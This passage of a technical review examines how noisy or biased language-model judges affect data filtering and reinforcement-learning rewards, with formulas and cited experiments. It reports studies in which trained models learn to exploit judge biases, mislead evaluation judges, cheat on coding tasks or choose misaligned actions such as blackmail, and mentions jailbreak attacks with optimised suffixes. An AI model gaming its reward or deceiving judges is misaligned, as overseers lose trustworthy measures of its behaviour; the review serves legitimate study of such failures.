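The judge removed 15.4% to 15.7% of the examples in seven parts of the collection, including three sets of mathematics problems, two sets made up largely of programming and other exercises, and tasks about tables and scientific papers. Reddy and colleagues attribute the similar rates for the mathematics sets to the judge scoring only surface content. Tied scores are a simpler explanation. If nearly all of these examples scored 0 and the cutoff fell among the zeros, choosing at random among them would remove about the same share of each set.

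On that reading, we can work out how many examples the judge considered at all unsafe. If a share s scored above 0 and the draw removed 15.5% of the rest, then

s + 0.155(1 − s) = 0.20

so s is about 5%. Roughly three quarters of the removed examples would then be ones that the judge had rated completely safe. This is an inference from the removal rates, since the paper doesn't give the distribution of scores.

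It would help explain why the judge did poorly as a filter. Reddy and colleagues compared it with their own method, which calculates how training on each example would change a model and removes those whose effect is most like that of training on unsafe answers. They trained four models on each selection and attacked them with harmful requests followed by a string of characters optimised to make the model comply. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

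| Model | No filtering | Random 20% removed | Judge's worst 20% removed | Their method's worst 20% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The judge's selection did slightly better than random removal for all four models, but each difference is within about two standard errors. Differences this small are roughly what we would expect if only a quarter of the judge's removals were informed.

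The judge seems to work better when it removes fewer examples. For the small Llama model, attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time with no filtering, 36.3% after the judge removed 5% of the examples, and 35.0% after it removed 10%. The other method did slightly better, with 35.0% at 5% removal and 33.7% at 10%. When the judge removed 40%, the success rate rose to 43.0%, higher than with no filtering. Reddy and colleagues think that beyond about 10% the judge ran out of harmful examples and began to remove ones that support safety. The figures are too noisy to show where removing more examples starts to raise the success rate, since the fall from 38.0% to 35.0% could easily be chance.

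Ties can't explain the whole gap between the methods. The collection contained little openly harmful text, and some of the examples that their method removed, such as short arithmetic problems and failed attempts to run code, would score 0 on any sensible reading of the safety rubric. If such examples do weaken a model's safety, more consistent scores wouldn't help the judge catch them, because the rubric measures how harmful a text is rather than how harmful it is to train on.

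A project can avoid random picks by setting its cutoff between two scores, even if this means removing 5% of the text instead of the planned 20%. It could also rank documents by a score with decimals.

### Small raters trained on a judge's scores

Many projects, like Peng and colleagues', have the judge score only a sample of documents and train a small rater to score the rest. For example, the similarity study that trained over 500 models scored 10 million documents, less than 0.1% of its collection, and used a simple classifier for the rest.

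A small rater removes much of the judge's random error. Training by least squares fits the average score of documents that look alike to the rater, so with enough examples

rater's score = average target score of similar documents + average systematic error on them

The rater doesn't learn the judge's random error, because that error averages zero. If the random error is 0.6 points and 100 scored documents share the same features, the error in their average score is about 0.06. But the rater does learn the judge's systematic error, because that error follows patterns in the documents, as the judge's real judgments do. For example, a rater trained on scores from the small LLaMA models that Maini and colleagues rejected would learn to flag harmless articles that contain alarming jokes. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a family of small language models, raises the same concern about training classifiers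 on text that a language model has scored.

Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, provide some evidence that the averaging works. Three open models acted as judges, scoring the educational value of web documents in 35 languages from 0 to 5, three times each. The researchers trained small raters on the scores for 500,000 of these documents, then compared the judges and raters with human scores for 511 other documents. On average, the raters' rankings were slightly closer to the human rankings than the judges' were. Ali and colleagues attribute part of this to the raters' continuous scores, which can separate documents that a judge would leave tied.

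Rathi and Radford got a less encouraging result when the labels had systematic errors. They had a weak classifier label documents as medical or not, then trained a much larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier was consistently worse than the weak one. When they labelled individual tokens instead, the larger classifier did better than the weak one, so some kinds of systematic error may be easier to overcome than others. A project that scores whole documents shouldn't count on a larger classifier to overcome systematic errors in the labels it's trained on.

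Training a rater also makes errors harder to notice. A small rater normally gives a document the same score every time, so any random error that didn't average out in training becomes permanent, and rerunning the rater won't reveal it. Raters also add their own errors because they can't distinguish some documents that should get different scores. A small classifier that detects slurs might give an insult the same score as an article on the history of the slur it uses.

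Good results after training don't rule out these errors. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) filtered training examples with either DeepSeek-V3, a large model, or a small classifier meant to reproduce its judgments. Chatbots trained on the two selections performed about equally well, and usually better than one trained on random examples. The classifier was therefore a good substitute for DeepSeek-V3, but if DeepSeek-V3 wrongly rejected some kind of useful text, both selections could have lacked it.

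### How much the choice of text can change a model

These errors matter only as far as the selected text changes the trained model. For alignment, the main evidence comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to misbehave by reading about AI systems that misbehave. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

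The models then answered questions in which an AI assistant had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, for example whether to build a successor loyal to its developers or to itself. There were two sets of questions, and the artificial documents described situations like those in only one of them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
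| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The filter flagged documents that contained terms on a blocklist, so the drop from 45% to 31% doesn't measure the effect of noise in a judge's scores. The filter removed 9.3% of the main training text, including sober and favourable discussion of AI as well as alarming discussion. A judge might be better at separating the alarming documents from the rest, but nobody has run that comparison here.

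Adding good documents worked much better than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as adding alone. A project that can write suitable documents may therefore not need a very accurate filter. The advantage lasted through later training as a chatbot. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later. If so, some of the bad text that a filter misses may do no harm, or may even help.

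A March 2026 follow-up from OpenAI, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, found that the effect was mostly confined to questions like these. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on 230,000 of the aligned documents and another on 230,000 of the misaligned ones. They then trained all copies, including one given neither set of documents, in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

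On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. In more varied conversations, the two models trained on either kind of document usually scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the model trained on neither. One exception was a test of whether the model would use blackmail, where the aligned documents helped more. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

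OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have helped by making alignment a more prominent subject for the model. If so, a judge that confused stories about good and bad AI systems would have done little harm in these tests, while one that rejected both would have removed something useful. But the experiment didn't include a filter, and it used about 340 million tokens of documents, compared with about 5.5 billion in the original study. It is therefore weak evidence about the effects of filtering a whole training collection.

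## What happens when a model is trained to raise noisy scores?

Rewarding a model for higher scores can make a scoring error that was rare at the start more common, because training changes what the model writes in ways that raise its scores. When a project instead uses scores to select documents, errors in the scores don't change the documents themselves.

### Reward models fitted to comparisons

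A reward model often learns from pairs of answers, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a reward and assumes that the gap between two rewards determines how often one answer beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−gap), where gap = reward of A − reward of B

If A wins a share p of the comparisons, the fitted gap is the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A share of 50% gives a gap of 0, and a share of 90% gives a gap of 2.20.

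Now suppose that each verdict flips at random with probability ε. A wins if it was preferred and the verdict didn't flip, or if B was preferred and the verdict did flip, so

observed preference = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

In Yagubyan's tests, about 14% of verdicts differed from the judge's usual one. With ε at 0.14, the reward model would learn these gaps:

| True preference for A | Observed preference | True gap | Learned gap |
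| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 79% | 2.20 | 1.31 |
| 99% | 85% | 4.60 | 1.76 |

The better answer still gets the higher reward, but the largest gaps shrink the most. At this flip rate, no learned gap can exceed 1.82, however strong the true preference is. If a developer adds a safety reward to a helpfulness reward, a very harmful answer might therefore lose too little on safety to cancel what it gains on helpfulness.

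The table probably exaggerates the problem because it is calculated as if every verdict were equally likely to flip. Yorke found that outcomes changed mostly when the judge had little or no preference. If clear verdicts rarely flip, the large gaps keep most of their size.

Flips also make training data less informative. If the flip rate is ε, ranking two answers of nearly equal quality with the same confidence takes about 1 ÷ (1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, or 1.9 times as many at a flip rate of 14%. More comparisons don't remove systematic error, and a reward model learns that error just as a small rater does.

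### Comparing answers within a group

Many projects now skip the reward model and use the judge's score as the reward. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight, and the judge scores each one. The software then turns each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

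Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. For four answers with scores of 5, 6, 6 and 7, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

Subtracting the average removes the judge's severity but not its random error, which differs from one answer to the next.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make the random error much more harmful, as *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains. The variance of the scores in a group is the variance in true quality plus the variance of the error. After the division, every group has a variance of 1, and the share that comes from quality is

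variance in quality ÷ (variance in quality + variance of error)

This is the formula for reliability, applied only to answers to one prompt. If the answers are equally good, the share of variance that comes from real differences in quality is zero. The advantages are then all noise, but they are as large as in a group whose answers do differ in quality.

In an example from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), one group has rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and another has 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After division by each group's standard deviation, both have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The model therefore gets as strong a push from the small differences in the second group as from the real differences in the first, even if the small ones are random error. Without the division, the push from the second group would be a tenth as strong.

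The problem gets worse as the answers become more alike. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the noise in the training update for a prompt, and the limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If the variance falls to a quarter and the random error stays the same, the limit quadruples. A model's answers to one prompt may well become more similar as it improves, so noise could matter most late in training.

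Some evidence suggests that leaving out the division helps. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* compares Llama 3.1 8B trained on a reward model's scores with and without the division. Leaving it out raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 57.0% to 61.2%, and on creative writing prompts from Arena-Hard from 61.1% to 68.1%. With two other training rewards that favoured varied answers, the AlpacaEval win rate also rose, but the creative writing result fell slightly with one of them. On mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference, as expected if its main drawback is that it magnifies noise.

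Those win rates came from a GPT-4o judge, so they don't show that people would prefer the answers. The experiment also used a reward model, which normally gives an answer the same reward every time. Its errors vary between answers but not between repeated calls on the same answer. Within one group, the algebra is the same for both kinds of error.

Developers have a reason to keep the division. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report training models for legal, tax and news work on many kinds of task at once, with rewards on different scales. Without the division, the tasks with the most widely spread rewards would have dominated training.

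A possible compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) tried this on models that recommend products or other items, where the reward was the share of people who had named an item. If only one answer in a group contains an item that anyone named, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that answer the same advantage whether one of 40 people named the item or all 40 did. In one run with such rewards, training broke down after about 850 steps. But in another, with a different model and a limit on the effect of answer length, dividing by the group's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the batch's. The paper therefore treats this magnification of a single person's vote as a worst case.

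When all the scores in a group are identical, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved a related result in *Correct Is Not Enough* for a reward that combines a judge's score for a model's reasoning with a measure of how much the reasoning helps a second model solve the problem. If the judge gives all pieces of reasoning the same score, the combined reward ranks them as a reward for success alone would.

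A judge whose scores cluster near the top of the scale, like the larger Qwen judge in Son and colleagues' study, could cause either problem. If its score were only one part of a reward that varies for other reasons, it would have little effect. If its score were the whole reward, many groups would get no signal, and in the rest the division would magnify small differences.

### Testing a judge before training

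A team can check in advance whether a judge's scores contain enough signal to train on. Chen and colleagues describe a test that needs no human scores:

1. Collect several answers to each of a fixed set of prompts, and have the judge score each answer several times with the same settings.
2. Calculate the variance of the repeated scores for each answer, and average over all answers. This is the variance of the judge's random error, V(judge).
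3. Pick one of the recorded scores for each answer at random, because training will use only one call. Calculate the variance of these scores among the answers to each prompt, and average over all possible picks and all prompts. This is V(observed).
4. Since V(observed) contains both real differences and random error, subtract V(judge) to find the signal, and divide by V(judge):

SNR² = (V(observed) − V(judge)) ÷ V(judge) = V(observed) ÷ V(judge) − 1

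SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. Here is a small invented example, with one prompt, four answers and two calls per answer:

| Answer | First call | Second call | Variance of the two scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0 |

V(judge) is the average of the last column, which is 1. Only A and C have two different scores, so there are four ways to pick one score per answer: 7, 6, 4, 5 (variance 1.67); 7, 6, 6, 5 (0.67); 9, 6, 4, 5 (4.67); and 9, 6, 6, 5 (3). The average of these variances, V(observed), is 2.5. So SNR² is 2.5 ÷ 1 − 1, or 1.5, and the SNR is about 1.2. A real test would need many more prompts, since estimates from four answers are very uncertain.

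Reliability within a group equals SNR² ÷ (1 + SNR²), or 0.6 in the example, so the SNR is another way to express it. High reliability over a whole collection doesn't guarantee a high SNR, because one model's answers to one prompt usually differ less from each other than documents in general do.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, give a formula that shows what an SNR means for training. Take an answer whose true quality is one standard deviation above the group's average. It should get a positive advantage, but random error can make the advantage negative. The noise in the answer's distance from the average has variance V(judge) × (1 − 1/G), where G is the number of answers in the group, because the answer's own error is also part of the average. If the errors are independent and normally distributed,

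P(right sign) = Φ(SNR ÷ √(1 − 1/G))

For groups of eight, the formula gives these probabilities:

| SNR | Reliability within the group | Advantage has the right sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.8 | 98% |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 70% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

Even at an SNR of 0.5, training pushes the model in the right direction more often than not, and the wrong pushes partly cancel over many prompts. Answers closer to the average get the wrong sign more often, but those mistakes matter less.

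Chen and colleagues used the test as a first filter for changes to a judge's model, its prompt, how long it reasoned or how many criteria it scored in one call. They found that it helped predict whether a reward would rise during training, though they call it an imperfect diagnostic. The rewards scored by judges included clarity, relevance, safety and adherence to a constitution, a written statement of the values a model should follow.

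For the constitution, human experts listed contested political and social issues in more than 100 countries. The researchers generated rules for how a model should handle each issue, along with questions designed to make the model break those rules. A judge then scored the answers against the rules and penalized refusals to discuss a subject. The average reward rose during training for both moderately and strongly contentious questions.

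A rising reward shows that the model learned to get higher scores from the judge, but it may not be following the constitution any better. A separate test of political neutrality provides better evidence. The larger finished model scored 97.3% on it, compared with 51.5% for the model it started from. But other stages of training were also meant to make the model follow the constitution, so this reward may account for only part of the improvement.

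Chen and colleagues warn that a judge with a good SNR may still disagree with human experts. A judge that scored every answer by its length, for example, would have an infinite SNR. They therefore used SNR to reject noisy judges rather than to choose the one with the highest ratio, and kept expert review as the test of validity.

Zheng and colleagues' own experiment shows that this can happen with a real judge. They took 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people with conflicting wishes and made 55 versions of each, changing the wording, order or layout but not the plan. Three judges scored the plans at temperature 0. When Gemini 3 Flash read the same text five times, its scores never changed. But across versions of the same plan, the variance of its scores averaged up to 1.72, depending on the type of plan. A variance of 1.72 is a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

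The test would therefore have given Gemini an infinite SNR, even though much of the difference between two scores could have come from presentation. A team could get a more realistic figure by scoring reworded versions of each answer as well as repeating the calls.

For medium and good plans, the variance due to presentation roughly doubled, from 0.59 for groups of two to 1.10 for groups of eight, averaged over the three judges. Zheng and colleagues attribute part of this to the judges changing how much weight they gave to each person. They tested only travel plans, but judging alignment also often means weighing competing interests, so a similar problem seems likely there.

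### How much random error can training tolerate?

Most experiments on this question use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in such rewards. Some of the rewards came from software that compared answers or ran tests, and others from language models acting as judges.

Two error rates describe a reward of this kind. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that get a 1, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that get a 0. If the errors are otherwise random,

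average reward = false-positive rate + J × correct reward

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The first term is the same for every answer, so subtracting the group's average removes it and leaves the correct signal multiplied by J. For random flips at rate ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor by which flips shrink a preference in a reward model's training data. For the lenient judge that Zhu tested on science answers, J would be about 0.9.

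In theory, a positive J slows learning but doesn't change its direction. At zero, the model learns nothing from the reward, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. The relation is exact only when the software doesn't divide by the group's spread. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of programming tasks in which the results broadly followed this pattern, though two rewards with the same J didn't always work equally well. At a J of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

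Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs, deliberately corrupted the test results used as rewards, and measured the trained models with the correct tests. When they reversed the results for a whole group of answers at a time, the average score at error rates up to 20% stayed within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% reached without errors. It fell by about 2 points at 30% and substantially at 40%. The test set had only 90 problems, and at the 20% rate the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

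A judge's random errors normally affect single answers, not whole groups, and these did more damage. The table shows the average share of tests that the trained models' programs passed, less a small penalty for badly formatted answers, at an error rate of 10%:

| What the errors reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| All results for a whole group | 88.3% | 89.5% |
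| One test's results for a whole group | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| All results for a single answer | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| A single test result for one answer | 85.2% | 86.4% |

J is 0.8 in all four noisy conditions, so it can't explain the differences between them. Dividing by the group's spread may partly explain them. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are correct. If an error reverses the whole group, every answer gets a 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If it reverses one answer, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, which strongly discourages the model from writing a correct program. But several of these figures come from only one or two training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

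Reward errors do more damage in some experiments than in others. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions and still raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. In the same study, training Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Another study found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors. It trained for a fixed time and penalised the model for moving far from its starting point, so the model had no chance to make up for slower learning.

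Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang conclude that noisy data is destructive to this kind of training, which seems to contradict Plesner and colleagues' conclusion. Zhu and Kang used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. They resolve the contradiction by pointing out that these errors weren't random. Rewarding a mistake the model already tends to make pushes it in the same wrong direction each time, while random errors push it in different directions.

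It is uncertain how far these results apply to alignment. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the reward is useless. In one experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's accuracy on a standard benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one suggestion is that the model had already seen the test questions. Experiments with such models could make noise look less harmful than it is.

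Random error should slow learning from alignment scores too, because the algebra of random error doesn't depend on the subject. Assuming that a judge's errors about alignment are mostly random is much less safe, because they often depend on features of the text, such as its style or clarity.

### Errors that training amplifies

Suppose a judge gives 1 point too many to answers with some irrelevant feature, and 2% of the model's answers have it. The error alone gives those answers an average advantage of 0.98, before any division by the spread of the scores. Training then makes such answers more common, and this can continue until nearly every answer has the feature. Random error can't build up this way, because it isn't tied to a feature the model can learn.

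Once every answer has the feature, the judge overrates them all equally, so the error no longer creates differences between answers. It disappears from the advantages, and a test like Chen and colleagues' would not detect it if a team ran the test only at the end of training.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a scoring error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can learn to cause it. In a controlled study of arithmetic, the damage grew with how much the model gained from an error and how often it encountered the error at the start of training. An error that gave undeserved credit only half the time didn't spread. In another study, researchers added eight biases to judges, and the models learned to exploit six of the biases after 68 to 478 training steps.

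A judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a weak judge checked answers to medical questions against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend, but even when the model was trained with that judge, other judges who didn't see the list preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The stronger judge applied the criteria more accurately, but the criteria left out part of what made an answer good.

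That result is probably more relevant to alignment than the mathematics results, since medical answers are open-ended and the criteria were written in words. Halo could have a similar effect, because a model could raise its alignment score just by writing more clearly. Clearer writing is probably easier to learn than better judgment about difficult requests, so much of the early improvement in the alignment score could come from clearer writing.

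Training doesn't always make a systematic error more common. In one study, faulty software tests accepted some wrong programs, which raised the training reward by about 8 points. The model's real performance was unaffected, and the errors didn't become more common over 800 steps, apparently because the model had no way to tailor its programs to the flaws in the tests.

### Over-optimisation

Researchers knew about this problem before language-model judges became common. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI used a large reward model as a stand-in for human preferences and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell, an effect called over-optimisation. It was less severe when the smaller reward models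 were made larger or trained on more data.

Normally distributed random error can't explain the fall. With such error, regression to the mean makes the gains smaller than the rewards suggest, but stricter selection still improves quality.

In 2024, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed that the result depends on how common very large errors are. If the error is independent of quality and large errors are rare enough, as in a normal distribution, further optimisation keeps improving quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common, the highest rewards may come almost entirely from error, so a model can get a very high reward with answers no better than before training. The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model, doesn't prevent this. The open reward models they examined didn't appear to have heavy-tailed errors.

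The error in a judge's score from 1 to 10 is limited, so the most extreme version of this result doesn't apply. Over-optimisation can still happen if the model learns to get a 10 for answers that don't deserve it. In one of Plesner and colleagues' runs, a judge with 4 billion parameters read the model's programs and predicted whether they would pass the tests. The judge's rewards kept rising, but the share of real tests passed peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model finished at 86.9%, close to the 88.4% reached when training used real tests. Plesner and colleagues ran each version only once and say the drop with the smaller judge is consistent with over-optimisation but doesn't prove it.

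A stronger judge may not be enough when there are no real tests to compare with. In another study covered by the review, models learned to exploit judges that didn't reason before scoring, regardless of the judges' size. Models trained with reasoning judges produced answers that also misled the separate judge used to measure their true quality. Gupta and Joshi therefore list protecting that separate judge as an open problem.

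### Do better judgments train better models?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested whether the judge that makes the fewest mistakes also produces the best model when used for training. They trained two small Qwen models to answer questions in medicine and science. The judge scored answers against a list of criteria for each question, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained models' answers.

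Ratings produced a better model than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of 8 with GPT-OSS-20B, the more capable of the two training judges. Yet GPT-OSS-20B's ratings agreed with the majority vote of three stronger models less often than its true-or-false verdicts did.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings help because they create fewer ties. If six answers in a group of eight get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and training treats those six answers the same. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings tested, and the share of groups with identical rewards in seven. The ratings were also more repeatable in seven of the eight settings. So a judge can be slightly less accurate on each criterion and still give a more useful signal.

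Most of the differences between the trained models were small, though. On a scale from 0 to 1, switching from verdicts to ratings changed a model's score by about 0.012 on average. Another experiment suggests how much of that could be noise. It compared a judge that gave only a verdict with one that gave a verdict and then an explanation. Since the explanation came after the verdict, any difference must come from the different prompt or from chance. The trained models' scores still differed by about 0.007 on average.

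Scoring all the criteria in one call is cheaper than scoring each in a separate call, but it produced more groups with identical rewards in all eight settings. Models trained on these scores did worse in 10 of 16 comparisons. The smaller judge also became more lenient, especially towards criteria in the first half of the list.

Other studies also find that accuracy on a fixed set of answers predicts training results only roughly. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which judges with 81% accuracy or less left a model worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. But in another, a checker far more accurate than a standard one improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In a third, a judge that used a checklist did worse than specialised reward models on a standard reward-model test, but trained better models.

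## How far does averaging over calls or judges help?

The simplest way to reduce random error is to score each document several times and average the results. If one call has a random error of σ, the average of k independent calls has a random error of σ/√k, so four calls cut the error to a half and sixteen cut it to a quarter.

### More calls to the same judge

To see what this does to reliability, rescale the scores so that their total variance is 1. For a single call with reliability ρ, the expected scores then have variance ρ and the random error has variance 1 − ρ. Averaging leaves the first part alone and divides the second by k:

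reliability of the average = ρ ÷ (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The reliability of an average over several calls can be calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula, which exam researchers use to predict how much more reliable a longer test would be. If a single call has a reliability of 0.6, the average of four calls has a reliability of (4 × 0.6) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.6), or about 0.86.

| Reliability of one call | 2 calls | 4 calls | 8 calls | 16 calls |
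| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) measured the gain from averaging repeated calls on RewardBench 2, a standard test for judges. Each of the 1,753 examples had a question and four answers, one of them better than the rest. GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 1 to 10, and an example counted as correct only if the best answer alone had the highest score. Accuracy was 71.7% with one call per answer and 81.5% with the average of eight, and three calls gave about 70% of that gain. On the safety questions, accuracy rose from 87.3% to 92.1%.

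Much of the improvement came from breaking ties, which counted as wrong. Ties fell from 20.4% of examples with one call to 4.5% with eight. Some were broken in favor of a worse answer, so the share of examples in which a worse answer alone scored highest rose from 7.9% to 14.0%. If every tie had been between the best answer and one other, and a coin toss had settled it, accuracy would have been about 82% with one call and 84% with eight. For a project that already breaks ties at random, the gain would therefore probably be closer to two percentage points than to ten.

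Extra replies can cost less than the first. Lail and Markham paid five times as much for eight replies as for one, because the provider charged for the prompt only once. The saving should be larger when the document is long and the judge returns only a digit. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, reached 79.2% with eight replies at 1.2 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 reply.

Close cases need many more calls. When a judge gives verdicts instead of scores, a team can take a majority vote over repeated calls. Yagubyan found that, on average, 11 calls are needed for the majority verdict to match that of 50 calls with 95% probability. If the judge had the same 13.6% chance of giving the minority verdict on every question, about three calls would be enough. But a question on which the judge gives the minority verdict 40% of the time needs about 65.

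Each call also has to generate a new reply, because averaging copies of the same reply does not reduce noise. When Anand (2026) first repeated a set of judgments in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, 99.8% of the repeats were stored copies of the earlier replies.

### What averaging one judge leaves behind

Averaging more calls only brings the result closer to the judge's expected score, which for the neighbourhood document is 0.6 points above the target. The random error of one call is also 0.6 points, so the typical error of an average of k calls is √(0.6² + 0.6²/k). This is 0.85 points for one call, 0.67 for four and 0.62 for sixteen, and it never falls below 0.6. Averaging over the token probabilities from a single call has the same limit.

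Averaging can make a ranking worse. Suppose a judge's expected scores put two documents in the wrong order, half a point apart. With a random error of 0.6 points, scoring each document once gives the right order by accident 28% of the time. Averaging four scores for each document lowers this to 12%.

In Keough's panel, adding judges removed more noise than repeating calls, and varying the wording of the prompt can help too. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, compares these options using simulated scores for 120 short written requests. Repeated calls with the same judge and wording agreed very well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.93. But once differences between judges and wordings counted as error, the reliability of a single call was only 0.74. Kishore's variances give these figures for four calls per text:

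| How the four calls are arranged | Reliability across judges and wordings |
| --- | --- |
| One judge, one wording, four times | 0.78 |
| One judge, four wordings | 0.84 |
| Two judges, each with the same two wordings | 0.88 |
| Four judges, one wording | 0.89 |
| Four judges, each with a different wording | 0.92 |

Giving each judge its own wording requires no extra calls, but every wording must describe the same criterion. The exact figures depend on variances that Kishore chose for illustration, so a team would need to estimate its own variances.

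Kishore also gave all the simulated judges a preference for long texts. An average over three judges and four wordings correlated at 0.88 with the simulated human scores, but it still added 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length, relative to those scores.

### How many independent votes does a panel have?

Real judges share some errors and not others, and the correlation between their errors determines how much a panel helps. If k judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of φ, their average has an error variance of

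σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) ÷ k

Independent judges would have an error variance of σ²/n, so the panel is worth

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges are worth nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, but only one if the correlation is 1. For any correlation φ above zero, the number of effective votes can't exceed 1/φ, however many judges a team adds. The formula resembles Spearman–Brown, where a high correlation between scores is good because it comes from real differences between documents. Here the correlation is between the judges' errors, so a higher value means that averaging helps less.

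*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models acted as judges on natural language inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item, and counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of those people. On the main dataset, MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. This made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

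The panel's majority vote did no better than the best single judge on most of the tests. RewardBench is an older test in which judges pick the better of two answers.

| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
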